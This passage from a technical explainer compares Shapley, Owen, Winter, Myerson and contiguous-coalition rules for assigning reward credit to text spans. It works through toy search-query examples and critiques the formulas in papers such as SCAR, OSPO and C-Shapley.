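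Kumar and colleagues also show that a redundant copy of a feature changes the credits of the other features, though the predictions stay the same. This objection is especially strong for text, because a language model can easily repeat itself. Suppose "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" are each enough for a perfect score of 1, so each gets 1/2. If the model writes the dress phrase twice, the query has three interchangeable phrases and each gets 1/3. The dress wording now gets 2/3 of the credit and the wedding wording gets 1/3, even though the search results haven't changed.

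### Contexts that never occur

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), by Marques-Silva and Huang, attributes misleading credits partly to the range of coalitions that Shapley's formula includes. In the original theory, any group of players could form, but some sets of features may be irrelevant to an explanation. The dress query has the same problem. "Elegant style" gets 0.033 of its 0.04 from the coalition in which it is the whole query, but hardly any shopper looking for a blue dress would search for that alone.

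One reply is to average over only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues describe this proposal, by Frye and colleagues, but object that the results then depend heavily on what the analyst already knows about the causes. This is less of a worry for text, whose order of writing is known. If only the reading order is used, "elegant style" gets −0.03, which agrees with the effect of deleting it.

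Crediting spans in the order they were written gives up symmetry. If a query contains two phrases that each have the same effect on the score and make the other redundant, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. That seems right for judging the decisions of a model that writes from left to right, since the second phrase was already redundant when the model wrote it. It seems arbitrary as an explanation of the score if the scorer treats the two phrases alike. Leave-one-out is no better, since it would credit neither phrase. Dividing credit between spans that can replace each other requires some averaging over unrealistic contexts.

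### Fair shares and logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva make the more basic objection that dividing a prediction fairly among features need not show which features the prediction depends on. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any member would break the guarantee.

One of their examples has three features that can each be 0 or 1. The model outputs the value of x₂ when x₁ is 1, and the value of x₃ when x₁ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantee this output, x₃ is irrelevant in their sense. They define v(S) as the average output over all possible values of the features outside S. With this definition, the formula gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ credits of −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, which add up to −1/2, the difference between the output of 0 and the average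 output of 1/2. The irrelevant feature x₃ gets a nonzero credit because it would matter if x₁ were unknown.

In this example, the irrelevant feature at least has the smallest credit in absolute value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can get more credit than a relevant one, however many yes-or-no features the function has. Huang and Marques-Silva also found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero, which can happen when positive and negative contributions cancel.

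The main defence is that credit and relevance are different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that people who see the credits will still be misled. It points out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko justified Shapley explanations by writing that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The disagreement is about what "influence" means. The null player axiom covers only features that make no difference in any coalition, and x₃ makes a difference in some. The theorem therefore still holds, but the plain-English version is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The defence works only if users know which of the two measures they are looking at.

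Almost the same objection applies to spans. Suppose a shopping site needs a query that scores at least 0.82. "Blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" are enough, with or without "elegant style", and no smaller set reaches that score. "Elegant style" is irrelevant by this standard but has a Shapley credit of 0.04. Shapley credits are therefore a poor substitute for the smallest passing sets when someone wants to know which phrases a passing score depends on.

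Another objection from Kumar and colleagues applies less well to spans. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest. This loses information when the features are numbers, but a span is either kept or deleted, so it has no size to ignore. Giving each step a fifth of the credit is sensible for the five-step proof that passes only when complete.

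Their warning about using credits as advice does apply. They give a model with a single input x and output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the input gets a credit of 2. Yet any change to x, including an increase, would lower the output. Similarly, a high credit for "blue midi dress" shows that the phrase helped this query, but not that more detail about the dress would help. The analyst would have to score a new query to find that out.

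Some evidence also suggests that people misread these numbers. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP measures but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Both studies concerned predictive models rather than generated text, so they are only indirect evidence about span credit. They are still a reason to test whether readers understand highlighted text before relying on it to audit a reward model.

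## The Owen value: grouping spans before sharing credit

The Shapley value averages over every order of arrival, including orders that scatter the words of a phrase among other phrases. Owen's 1977 value averages only over orders that keep together each group the analyst has fixed beforehand. It divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. While it divides one group's share, every other group is either entirely present or absent.

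He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula. In the notation used here, with m groups, the Owen value of span j in a group of g spans is

O_j = Σ_R Σ_S [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(R, S and j) − v(R and S) ]

R runs over every set of other groups, including the empty set, and S runs over every set of other spans from j's group. The last bracket is the change in score when j joins a text made of all the spans in R's groups plus the spans in S. The first two brackets are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within j's group. Together they average this change over all orders that keep each group's spans consecutive. If every span is its own group, or all spans share one group, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

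### The dress query in two groups

Suppose the analyst groups "blue midi dress" with "summer wedding" and leaves "elegant style" on its own. The pair scores 0.85 alone and adds 0.72 when it comes after "elegant style", so its share is the average, 0.785. "Elegant style" adds 0.10 when it comes first and −0.03 when it comes second, so its average share is 0.035.

The next step splits the pair's 0.785 between its two spans. "Blue midi dress" adds 0.60 to an empty query, 0.55 to "summer wedding", 0.55 to "elegant style" and 0.47 to both of them together. These four gains have equal weight, so its credit is their average, 0.5425. "Summer wedding" gets the remaining 0.2425. The three credits sum to 0.82 and are very close to the Shapley values of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.04.

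This calculation uses the score of "blue midi dress" with "elegant style", a text with a gap where "summer wedding" used to be. Owen's rule allows this combination because "elegant style" is a complete group and "blue midi dress" belongs to the group whose credit is being split. The phrases don't have to be adjacent in the text. With so few phrases, the rule doesn't reduce the number of coalitions to score. All eight are still needed, and the rule excludes only the two orders in which "elegant style" arrives between the other phrases.

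### Symmetry within and between groups

Owen showed that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums of scores) are the same as for the Shapley value. The other two axioms are weaker forms of Shapley's symmetry axiom. Two spans in the same group get equal credit if the scorer treats them alike, and two groups get equal totals if the scorer treats them alike as wholes. Spans that the scorer treats alike can still get different credit if they are in different groups.

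That can be an advantage. In the query where any one phrase is enough for a perfect score, repeating the dress phrase raised the dress wording's Shapley share from 1/2 to 2/3. If the analyst groups the two copies, the group gets 1/2, each copy gets 1/4, and "summer wedding" keeps its 1/2, so repeating the phrase no longer increases the dress wording's share.

The grouping has to match the redundancy, though. If one copy of the dress phrase shares a group with "summer wedding", the other copy gets 1/2 and the grouped phrases get 1/4 each. The two copies together then get 3/4, which is worse than with no groups.

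Equal totals for groups also look odd when the groups differ in size. In the five-step proof that passes only when complete, steps 1 to 4 could form one group and step 5 another. Neither group is worth anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. Step 5 then receives four times as much as any other step, although all five are equally necessary.

*Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* (Besner, 2018) describes a family of values that give groups unequal weights. Earlier work by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga sets each group's weight to its number of members, which would give every step of the proof 1/5. However, this weighting violates the null player axiom. Besner writes that a player who contributes nothing can still receive credit for adding to its group's weight. That may be reasonable in politics, but in training it would encourage padding the text.

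The Owen value can also be derived without additivity. A 2007 result by Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya, reported by He and colleagues, replaces both additivity and the null player axiom with marginality. Under marginality, a span that makes the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same credit in both. Marginality seems easier to defend than a rule about adding scores together. It also rules out splitting credit equally among all non-null spans, because "elegant style" would then gain credit if the other phrases improved, even if its own contributions stayed the same.

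*Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (Vidal-Puga, 2002) attributes another justification to Calvo, Lasaga and Winter, which needs only efficiency and balanced contributions. For two spans in the same group, balance means that deleting either one changes the other's credit by the same amount. In the dress query, deleting "summer wedding" would raise the credit for "blue midi dress" by 0.0325, to 0.575. Deleting "blue midi dress" would also raise the credit for "summer wedding" by 0.0325, to 0.275.

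### Groups inside groups

Text has more than one level of grouping, since words form phrases, phrases form clauses and clauses form sentences. According to Besner, Owen suggested extending his value to unions that contain smaller, closer groups. Winter developed the idea in 1989 in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. Vidal-Puga illustrates it with the European Parliament, where members belong to parties and parties of similar ideology belong to wider alliances.

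A levels structure is a series of partitions that runs from single spans up to the whole text. Each group at one level consists of complete groups from the level below. Winter's value is a span's average marginal contribution over all orders that keep every group at every level together. If eight spans are the leaves of a tree that always branches in two, each of the seven branch points allows two orders, so there are 2⁷ = 128 admissible orders instead of 40,320.

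A group's total depends only on texts in which the group is complete or absent. This removes the inconsistency in the example where a scorer requires "blue", "midi" and "dress". In that example, merging the first two words cuts their Shapley total from 2/3 to 1/2. If the two words form a group, they get 1/4 each, and their total is 1/2 whether or not the analyst splits the phrase.

The same property gives some protection from misleading fragments. Suppose a review contains "not boring" and the tree keeps the two words together. The scorer's output for text with "boring" but without "not" can affect how the pair's credit is divided between the two words, but not the pair's total. The documentation of SHAP, the software package that Cao and colleagues use for SCAR, makes the same point about correlated features, whose total credit doesn't depend on the model's behaviour when perturbation breaks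 the correlation.

Owen and Winter treated the groups as facts about the players. Party members negotiate together, and in Vidal-Puga's bargaining procedure each group sends a representative to the next round with the group's resources. Phrases don't bargain, so an analyst needs another reason to group them. The reason could be that their meanings overlap, that grouping them produces better-formed partial texts, or that it requires less computation. These reasons may lead to different trees.

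### How PartitionExplainer descends the tree

SHAP's PartitionExplainer takes a scoring function, a rule for hiding features and a tree of features, and it computes credits recursively from the top of the tree. For four spans grouped as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the full calculation goes as follows:

1. Score the empty text and the full text. The difference is the total to share.
2. Score {1, 2} alone and {3, 4} alone. This gives two changes for each pair, one when it arrives first and one when it arrives second.
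3. Open {1, 2} with spans 3 and 4 absent. Score span 1 alone and span 2 alone, which shows how the pair's change divides in each of its two orders.
4. Open {1, 2} again with spans 3 and 4 present, and score the text with only span 1 or only span 2 added.
5. Do the same for {3, 4}, with spans 1 and 2 absent and then present.
6. Average the four changes recorded for each span.

The procedure scores 12 of the 16 coalitions and skips the four that take one span from each pair. One of the skipped coalitions is {2, 3}, which is unbroken text but crosses a group boundary. The procedure does score {1, 3, 4}, even though it has a gap.

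The documentation calls the results Owen values, but a contributor to the project objects on GitHub that they are the Winter value of the hierarchical clustering. By the usual definitions, the contributor is right whenever the tree has more than one level of groups. Owen himself suggested the extension to more levels, so the disagreement is only about the name.

SHAP's documentation gives the cost as quadratic in the number of features for a balanced tree, and counting confirms it. The recursion visits a branch point d levels below the top in 2ᵈ different contexts, and each visit needs two new scores. With the empty and full texts, the number of scorings is

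2 + 2 × Σ 2ᵈ

where the sum runs over all branch points. In a perfectly balanced tree with n spans, this equals 2 + 2(n² − 1)/3. Eight spans need 44 scorings instead of 256, and sixteen need 172 instead of 65,536.

The saving depends on the tree being balanced. If the tree splits off one span at a time, it has one branch point at each depth, and the formula gives exactly 2ⁿ scorings. Sixteen spans then need all 65,536 scorings, so the tree saves nothing. Trees between these extremes need an intermediate number of scorings.

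PartitionExplainer's tree format merges two groups at a time. The related CoalitionExplainer, which SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes, accepts any nested hierarchy, so a group can have more than two parts. The computation at a branch point with K parts grows as 2ᴷ, so a flat list of ten sentences under one heading would take about as much computation as an ordinary Shapley calculation.

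Users can also cap the number of scorings. If the recursion reaches the cap before it splits a group, the scores show what the group contributed but not how to divide that contribution among its spans. A default rule then sets any credits for those spans.

### From a parse to span credits in SCAR

Cao and colleagues use grammar both to choose spans and to group them. For medium-length responses, a constituency parse determines the spans. A "heuristic parsing algorithm" then arranges them into nested groups, and the SHAP package computes the credits from the resulting tree.

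A parse of "A blue dress for a summer wedding" would separate "a blue dress" from "for a summer wedding", then divide the second part into "for" and "a summer wedding". With these three pieces as spans, SCAR's method would first measure how each of the two large parts changes the reward, both alone and with the other present. It would then do the same for "for" and "a summer wedding", once with "a blue dress" absent and once with it present. For each combination, blanks replace the missing spans and the reward model scores the result. SHAP then averages the changes in score into one credit per span.

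The tree reduces the number of broken texts but doesn't eliminate them. In this example, the credit of "for" still depends on the score of "A blue dress for" followed by blanks. At any point in the recursion, the method splits only the branch it is opening and leaves the other groups intact. That should help a reward model trained on complete answers, though Cao and colleagues do not measure whether it does.

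They also leave the grouping algorithm unspecified. It may reuse the upper part of the constituency parse, or it may be SHAP's default. When the user supplies no tree, SHAP's PartitionExplainer uses a clustering built into the hiding rule, and the package includes a hiding rule for text. A constituency parse cannot supply the tree when the spans are whole sentences, because it describes the structure within a sentence, not the relations between sentences.

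This omission matters because the complexity depends on the tree's shape. Cao and colleagues write that the Owen approximation reduces the complexity from exponential to quadratic, but they don't state the condition that the tree be balanced. English sentences often nest each phrase inside the one before, as in "a man who finds a letter that reveals a secret". A tree that follows such a parse is lopsided, so the complexity can be far above quadratic. A heuristic that splits the text near the middle would avoid this problem but might cut through phrases. SCAR's actual trees may therefore give quadratic complexity, but using a tree doesn't guarantee it.

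*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a later account of SCAR by one of its developers, prints an Owen formula that averages the marginal contribution of a span's whole group but omits the step that divides it among the members. Applied to the dress query, the formula would give "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" 0.785 each. With the 0.035 for "elegant style", the credits would total 1.605, almost twice the score of the query. This is probably a slip in the notation, because Zhang describes subsets within a span's own group and says that the SHAP package does the computation. Anyone who implements the printed formula would still lose the efficiency property, which SCAR relies on to keep the total reward unchanged.

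### What another grouping changes

The same eight scores give slightly different credits when the analyst groups the dress query in other ways.

| Grouping | Blue midi dress | Summer wedding | Elegant style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 0.5400 | 0.2400 | 0.0400 |
| Dress with wedding | 0.5425 | 0.2425 | 0.0350 |
| Wedding with style | 0.5350 | 0.2425 | 0.0425 |
| Dress with style | 0.5425 | 0.2350 | 0.0425 |

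No span's credit changes by more than 0.0075, because the grouping affects only how the joint effect of all three phrases, −0.03, is divided. The Owen value divides each joint effect equally among the groups involved, then equally among the spans involved within each group, so two spans split a pair effect in half whether or not they share a group. For the three-phrase effect, the Shapley value gives each phrase −0.01, while the Owen value gives −0.015 to the phrase on its own and −0.0075 to each of the others.

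SHAP's documentation notes that the Owen and Shapley values agree for linear models. By this argument, they also agree for any scorer whose spans interact only in pairs. An analyst who is confident that a scorer meets this condition can choose the tree based only on how much computation it requires.

Suppose instead that many spans interact. A query contains a product name and four details. It scores 1 if it has the name and at least one detail, or all four details without the name, and 0 otherwise. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) discusses this kind of game, called an apex game, in which one strong player needs any one of several weak players to win. The name's credit depends heavily on how the spans are grouped.

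| Grouping | Name | Details |
|---|---:|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 0.60 | 0.10 each |
| Name alone; all four details together | 0 | 0.25 each |
| Name alone; details in two pairs | 0.33 | 0.17 each |
| Name with one detail; other details alone | 0.75 | 0.25 for the grouped detail, 0 for the rest |

The name gets no credit when the details form one group because it is then added either to an empty query, which still fails, or to a query with all four details, which already succeeds. The name matters only when the query contains some but not all of the details, and the grouping excludes those cases. A reader who saw only the credits of 0 and 0.25 would conclude that the name was useless. All four rows are calculated correctly from the same scores.

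A lopsided tree can also skew the credits. If the five-step proof sits in a tree that splits off one step at a time, the credits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. All five steps affect the score in the same way, so the differences come entirely from the tree. This is a concern for any method that follows the nesting of English sentences, because an early phrase could get more credit than a deeply nested one for the same joint effect.

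Averaging over groupings would remove the dependence on the choice of grouping. Wiese notes that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values. For the dress query, the three groupings in the table average to exactly the Shapley values of 0.54, 0.24 and 0.04. But an average that treats all spans alike also removes the benefit of keeping duplicates together. Comparing a few plausible trees is more informative because it shows whether a span's credit changes sign between them. If it does, that credit shouldn't be presented as a finding about the scorer.

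Some evidence from domains other than text suggests that the choice of groups matters in practice. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that the usefulness of the Owen value depends critically on how the analyst defines the groups. It finds that common ways of dividing images, such as straight cuts or clusters of similar neighbouring pixels, violate consistency conditions across the levels of a hierarchy. Its own grouping, designed to keep meaning aligned across levels, gave more accurate attributions than other versions of SHAP on image and tabular data.

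Like those image segmentations, a parse tends to group neighbours. That is sensible for "not boring", but two sentences that repeat the same praise at opposite ends of a review will usually be in distant branches. Grouping by similarity of meaning would bring them together, at the risk of separating words that depend on each other grammatically. Cao and colleagues compare tokens with larger constituents, but they don't compare different trees over the same spans, so the effect of the grouping on SCAR's credits remains unmeasured.

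## Restricting coalitions to contiguous spans

Unlike SCAR, OSPO uses no tree to group the spans. Nath and colleagues score only contiguous coalitions, which are sets of consecutive spans with no gap. The empty text counts as one of them. Their credit for span j is

φ_j = (1 / |C_j|) × Σ_S [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over the coalitions in C_j, and |C_j| is the number of coalitions in it. A coalition S belongs to C_j if it is contiguous, excludes j, and stays contiguous when j is added. C_j therefore consists of the empty coalition, the runs of spans that end just before j, and the runs that start just after it. Nath and colleagues call this unweighted mean an Owen value, but "contiguous average" is a clearer name.

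In one of their illustrations, the third phrase of a query is "coats". Adding it to the two phrases before it raises the search score from 0.50 to 0.72, a marginal contribution of 0.22. Its average marginal contribution over all coalitions is 0.26, so "coats" must add more than 0.22 in at least one other coalition.

If runs can have any length, each span in a text of n spans has n coalitions. Span j can join the empty text, any of the j − 1 runs on its left, or any of the n − j runs on its right. The contiguous average therefore gives the comparison with the empty text a weight of 1/n, as the Shapley value does. It spreads the remaining weight over only n − 1 coalitions, while Shapley's formula spreads it over every nonempty coalition without j.

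Nath and colleagues restrict coalitions to contiguous spans for two reasons. Skipping segments would produce incoherent fragments that may distort the reward, and the restriction greatly reduces the number of texts to score.

Contiguity rules out false joins such as "The film is not funny". But a contiguous span can still end in the wrong place, as S0 to S5 did in the twelve-sentence example, so the reward model's sensitivity to endings remains a problem.

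### The dress query without the gap

Of the dress query's eight coalitions, only the pair "blue midi dress" and "elegant style" has a gap. The table lists every coalition that each phrase can join, using the same scores as before, four of which are invented.

| Phrase | Coalitions it joins | Changes in score | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Blue midi dress | empty; "summer wedding"; "summer wedding" and "elegant style" | 0.60, 0.55, 0.47 | 0.540 |
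| Summer wedding | empty; "blue midi dress"; "elegant style" | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.267 |
| Elegant style | empty; "summer wedding"; "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding" | 0.10, 0.05, −0.03 | 0.040 |

The credits of "blue midi dress" and "elegant style" equal their Shapley values, but only by coincidence. In this game, "blue midi dress" adds 0.55 to either of the other phrases, and "elegant style" adds 0.05 to either of the others, so leaving out one of the two comparisons for each phrase, as the rule does, doesn't change its credit.

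"Summer wedding" gets 0.267 instead of 0.24 because the contiguous average leaves out its smallest marginal contribution, the 0.17 it adds to a query that already has both other phrases. Those two phrases aren't adjacent, so they don't form a contiguous coalition.

### Credits that miss the total

The three credits add up to 0.847, but the query scored 0.82, so the formula violates efficiency, which requires the credits to sum to the total reward. This three-phrase example contradicts Nath and colleagues, who state several times that the credits sum to the total reward and write that restricting the coalitions preserves the "core fairness guarantees" of the Shapley value.

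The proof of Lemma A.1 in their appendix assumes efficiency but doesn't need it. The lemma concerns the step that turns credits into training signals, and shows that the signals average to the response's own advantage whatever its length. The proof divides each credit by the sum of the credits, so it works for any nonzero sum. The failure of efficiency matters more to someone who reads the credits as shares of the score.

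The credits add up to the wrong total because the full text's score enters only two of them. Removing an inner span leaves a gap, so the remaining spans do not form a contiguous coalition. Only the first and last spans can join a contiguous coalition to make the full text, and that comparison has a weight of 1/n in each of their credits. With eight spans, the full text's score has a combined weight of only a quarter in the sum of the credits, and the rest of the sum comes from the scores of partial texts.

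The error can be large, as in the five-step proof that passes only when complete. Step 1 gets 1/5 because it completes the proof when it joins steps 2 to 5, and step 5 gets 1/5 for completing steps 1 to 4. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are just as necessary, but they get nothing because they don't change the score of any coalition they are allowed to join. The credits add up to 0.4, although the proof scored 1.

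A cap on the length of runs makes this worse. Nath and colleagues cap runs at eight spans in their main experiments. Completing the full text of a query with ten or more phrases would require a run of at least nine, so the full text's score is not used in any of the credits, even though the method always computes it. Some of their fashion queries have twelve or more phrases.

A different average over the same texts would make the credits add up to the total again. The text starts as a single span and grows by adding the next span on the left or the right. The dress query can grow in four such orders, two starting from "summer wedding" and one from each end. Averaging each span's marginal contributions over these orders gives credits of 0.5225, 0.275 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.82 because every order ends with the full query. This rule also needs no text with gaps. It still gives no credit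 to the middle steps of the proof, because the last step added is always step 1 or step 5.

### Interchangeable spans with different credit

Symmetry also fails, even when the total is correct. Suppose a query consists of "navy", "blue" and "dress", in that order, and a scorer gives 1 if "dress" appears with at least one of the colours and 0 otherwise. The scorer treats "navy" and "blue" identically.

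"Navy" can join the empty text, "blue", or "blue dress". The score stays at 0 in the first two cases and at 1 in the last, so "navy" gets 0. "Blue" can join "dress" directly, which raises the score from 0 to 1, so it gets 1/3. "Dress" gets the other 2/3. The Shapley value gives each colour 1/6. Swapping the colours in the query would swap their contiguous averages but not change the score.

Position also affects how neighbouring spans share credit for a joint effect. Suppose "noise" and "cancelling" are separate spans in a query of eight, and the score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If they are the first two spans, "noise" can join seven runs that contain "cancelling", from "cancelling" alone to everything after "noise". "Cancelling" can join only one run that contains "noise", which is "noise" alone. The credits are therefore 7/8 for "noise" and 1/8 for "cancelling". If they are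 the last two spans, "noise" gets 1/8 and "cancelling" gets 7/8. They get equal credit only if they are in the exact middle of the query.

This unevenness is a problem for training because neither word adds to the reward without the other. An algorithm that reinforces "noise" seven times as strongly as "cancelling" would be doing so because of their positions in the query.

The other two Shapley axioms, null player and linearity, still hold. A span that never changes any coalition's score gets zero credit, because its marginal contributions are all zero and so is their average. Each credit is linear in the scores because it is a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend only on the span's position and the number of spans.

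### Interactions at a distance

An inner span can join a run on its left or a run on its right, but not both at once. The contiguous average therefore doesn't measure what the span adds when the text on both sides is present, which is what an editor considers when deciding whether to cut a sentence from the middle of a paragraph. For the first and last spans, the average does include the comparison between the full output with and without the span.

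Distant spans can affect each other's credit only through runs that contain both. Suppose that the first and last phrases of an eight-phrase query raise the score by 1 when both are present, and nothing else has an effect. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. The contiguous average gives each only 1/8, because just one of its eight coalitions contains the other phrase. Together they receive 1/4, which leaves three quarters of the effect unassigned.

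When runs can have any length, the credits include (n + 1 − d)/n of the joint effect of two spans that are d positions apart in a text of n spans. This fraction falls linearly with distance. Neighbours have d = 1, so the credits include all of their joint effect, though the two spans may share it unevenly.

Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their credits may underrepresent dependencies between segments that aren't adjacent. The main cause is the rule that coalitions must be contiguous, although they attribute the problem to the random sampling of coalitions. In the eight-phrase example, the effect disappears even when the analyst scores every contiguous coalition, because the rule excludes the comparisons needed to detect it.

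We don't know how much this distorts real credits, because Nath and colleagues do not compare their values with exact Shapley values. The comparison would take 256 searches for a query of eight phrases. It would be worth doing on a few hundred queries, because the dress example is too small and simple to show the typical size of the error.

### Myerson's value for players on a line

The contiguous average is more closely related to the value Roger Myerson published in 1977 than to Owen's. It isn't an Owen value for any grouping, because Owen's rule starts from separate groups and contiguous runs overlap. Every Owen value also adds up to the full score, which the contiguous average need not do. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes Myerson's setting as a network whose members communicate directly or through intermediaries. If a coalition falls into disconnected pieces, its score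 is the sum of the pieces' scores. The Myerson value is the Shapley value computed with these scores.

The natural network for a text is a line that links each span to the ones before and after it. The connected coalitions are then unbroken runs of spans, and a coalition with a gap gets the sum of its runs' scores. Like Shapley's rule, this rule considers every order of arrival, but the analyst only has to score contiguous texts.

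In the dress query, the substitution changes only the score for "blue midi dress" with "elegant style", from 0.65 for the joined text to 0.70, the sum of the separate scores of 0.60 and 0.10. Adding "summer wedding" between them therefore raises the score by 0.12 instead of 0.17. The Myerson credits are 0.548 for "blue midi dress", 0.223 for "summer wedding" and 0.048 for "elegant style", which add up to 0.82 before rounding.

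Unlike the contiguous average, this calculation includes cases where an inner span has text on both sides. It compares the score of the run containing the span with the sum of the scores of the two pieces left when the span is removed. The run's score is measured, but the sum is only an assumed score for the text without the span. In the five-step proof, this calculation gives every step its fair 1/5, because every incomplete piece scores 0.

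*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026) applies the same theory to road segments and states exactly when the assumption is correct. Adding up the pieces reproduces all the original scores only if no disconnected coalition has a joint effect of its own. In the dress query, "blue midi dress" and "elegant style" have a joint effect of −0.05. The Myerson value splits that effect equally among all three phrases, so "summer wedding" receives a third of it despite not contributing to it. That third is the whole difference between its Shapley credit of 0.24 and its Myerson credit of 0.223.

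Myerson added up the values of a coalition's connected pieces because, as *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) explains, he held that players who are not connected should not be able to cooperate. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026) applies this to political parties that can form coalitions only with parties they can communicate with. In its example, the network splits four parties into two pairs, and a party contributes only if its partner is already present. Phrases in a query are not limited this way, because a search engine processes "blue midi dress" and "elegant style" together whether or not another phrase comes between them.

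The Myerson value is the only way of assigning credit that satisfies two axioms, which *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) calls component efficiency and equal bargaining power. Component efficiency means that the credits in each connected piece of the network add up to that piece's score. Equal bargaining power means that removing a link changes the credits of the two players it joined by the same amount. If the analyst removes the link between "blue midi dress" and "summer wedding", both credits rise by 0.052, from 0.548 to 0.600 for "blue midi dress" and from 0.223 to 0.275 for "summer wedding".

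These axioms allow credit for irrelevant text. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* gives a path-sharing rule for networks without loops, under which the players on the path between two others share in the value of connecting them. On a line, if the first and last of eight phrases are worth 1 together and the rest have no effect, all eight get 1/8, so the six in between get three quarters of the credit. Those six are null players in the original game, so the Myerson value violates Shapley's null player axiom, which the contiguous average satisfies. The Myerson value also violates symmetry, giving "navy", "blue" and "dress" 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

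### C-Shapley

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applied Myerson's idea to text eight years before OSPO. OSPO cites neither this paper nor Myerson's. The 2018 paper explains the decisions of text classifiers, so the players are the words of the input. A coalition's score is the log probability of the predicted class when padding replaces the words outside the coalition.

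Chen and colleagues' argument for using connected words closely resembles the one in OSPO. Their example is a line from a film review, "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" means little on its own but matters next to "heartwarming". Computing the exact Shapley value also requires scoring "It not heartwarming", which rarely occurs in real text and may mean nothing to a trained model. They suggest that comparing "not heartwarming" with "heartwarming" captures nearly the same information.

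C-Shapley, with C for "connected", considers only the runs U that contain word i and lie within k positions of it. If a run has u words, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_U [ 2 / ((u + 2)(u + 1)u) ] × [ v(U) − v(U without i) ]

The weight comes from words arriving in random order. When i arrives, U is the unbroken run of arrived words around it if the rest of U has already arrived and the two words bordering U have not. In a random order of these u + 2 words, this happens with probability 2/((u + 2)(u + 1)u).

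That reasoning fails at the ends of a text, where a run has one bordering word or none. The probability is then 1/((u + 1)u) with one bordering word and 1/n for the whole text. Chen and colleagues print the same weight formula for every run, and their proof assumes two bordering words. For "blue midi dress" in the three-phrase query, the printed weights sum to 0.45, although the weights in an average should sum to 1. As printed, the formula gives credits that total about 0.445 instead of 0.82.

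With the corrected weights, C-Shapley over the whole text equals the Myerson value if the score of a gapped text is the sum of its pieces' scores. This condition is needed because removing i from the middle of U leaves a gap. Chen and colleagues write that the method evaluates only runs of consecutive words, but in these cases their formula requires scoring a gapped text unless the analyst adds up the pieces' scores instead.

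They also prove a bound on the difference between C-Shapley and the Shapley value. Roughly, the bound assumes that a word has little statistical dependence on words outside its neighbourhood, or on words that do not touch the run around it, once the other words of the run are known. This must hold whether or not the classifier's output is also known. If this dependence is at most ε, the average error is at most 6ε. The printed weights contradict this bound, because they give the wrong answer even when ε is zero. Correcting the weights at the edges repairs the argument for a neighbourhood that covers the whole text.

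Even then, the guarantee would not cover OSPO. The bound is an average over many texts, so it does not limit the error for any particular one. The proof also requires the score to be a log probability, because it rewrites differences in the score as measures of statistical dependence. NDCG and reward model outputs are not log probabilities. The condition on distant words is also doubtful for ordinary prose, since a reviewer can make a complaint in the first sentence and withdraw it in the last.

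Chen and colleagues tested the approach on three classifiers: a convolutional network that judges film reviews, another that reads news articles character by character, and a recurrent network that sorts questions and answers by topic. Each attribution method could use four scores per word. They then masked the words with the highest credits and measured how far the classifier's log odds for its original prediction fell, averaged over 1,000 test texts. A larger fall means the method found words the classifier relied on.

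C-Shapley, which uses only connected runs, beat the other methods by a large margin on the recurrent network. On the news classifier, C-Shapley and L-Shapley both outperformed the rest. L-Shapley computes an ordinary Shapley value within a small neighbourhood, so it includes coalitions with gaps. On the film reviews, L-Shapley was best, and C-Shapley and KernelSHAP were slightly worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that L-Shapley did poorly on the recurrent network because it used only the immediate neighbours of each word, while that network picks up longer phrases.

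These results support using short runs to find important words, but they do not test the C-Shapley formula. The version in the experiments scored every run of up to four words and fitted a weighted regression to the scores, as KernelSHAP does with arbitrary coalitions, so the formula's faulty weights had no effect on the results. The experiments also measured only how well a method ranks words, not whether its credits divide the score correctly.

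### When separate pieces do not add up

The table compares the Shapley value with three related values on the dress query. The Owen row groups "blue midi dress" with "summer wedding". The second-to-last column concerns the gapped text formed by "blue midi dress" and "elegant style", and the last column concerns the four Shapley axioms applied to the original scores.

| Rule | Blue midi dress | Summer wedding | Elegant style | Total | Scores the gapped text | Axioms it can break |
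|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5400 | 0.2400 | 0.0400 | 0.8200 | yes | none |
| Owen value | 0.5425 | 0.2425 | 0.0350 | 0.8200 | yes | symmetry |
| Contiguous average | 0.5400 | 0.2667 | 0.0400 | 0.8467 | no | efficiency, symmetry |
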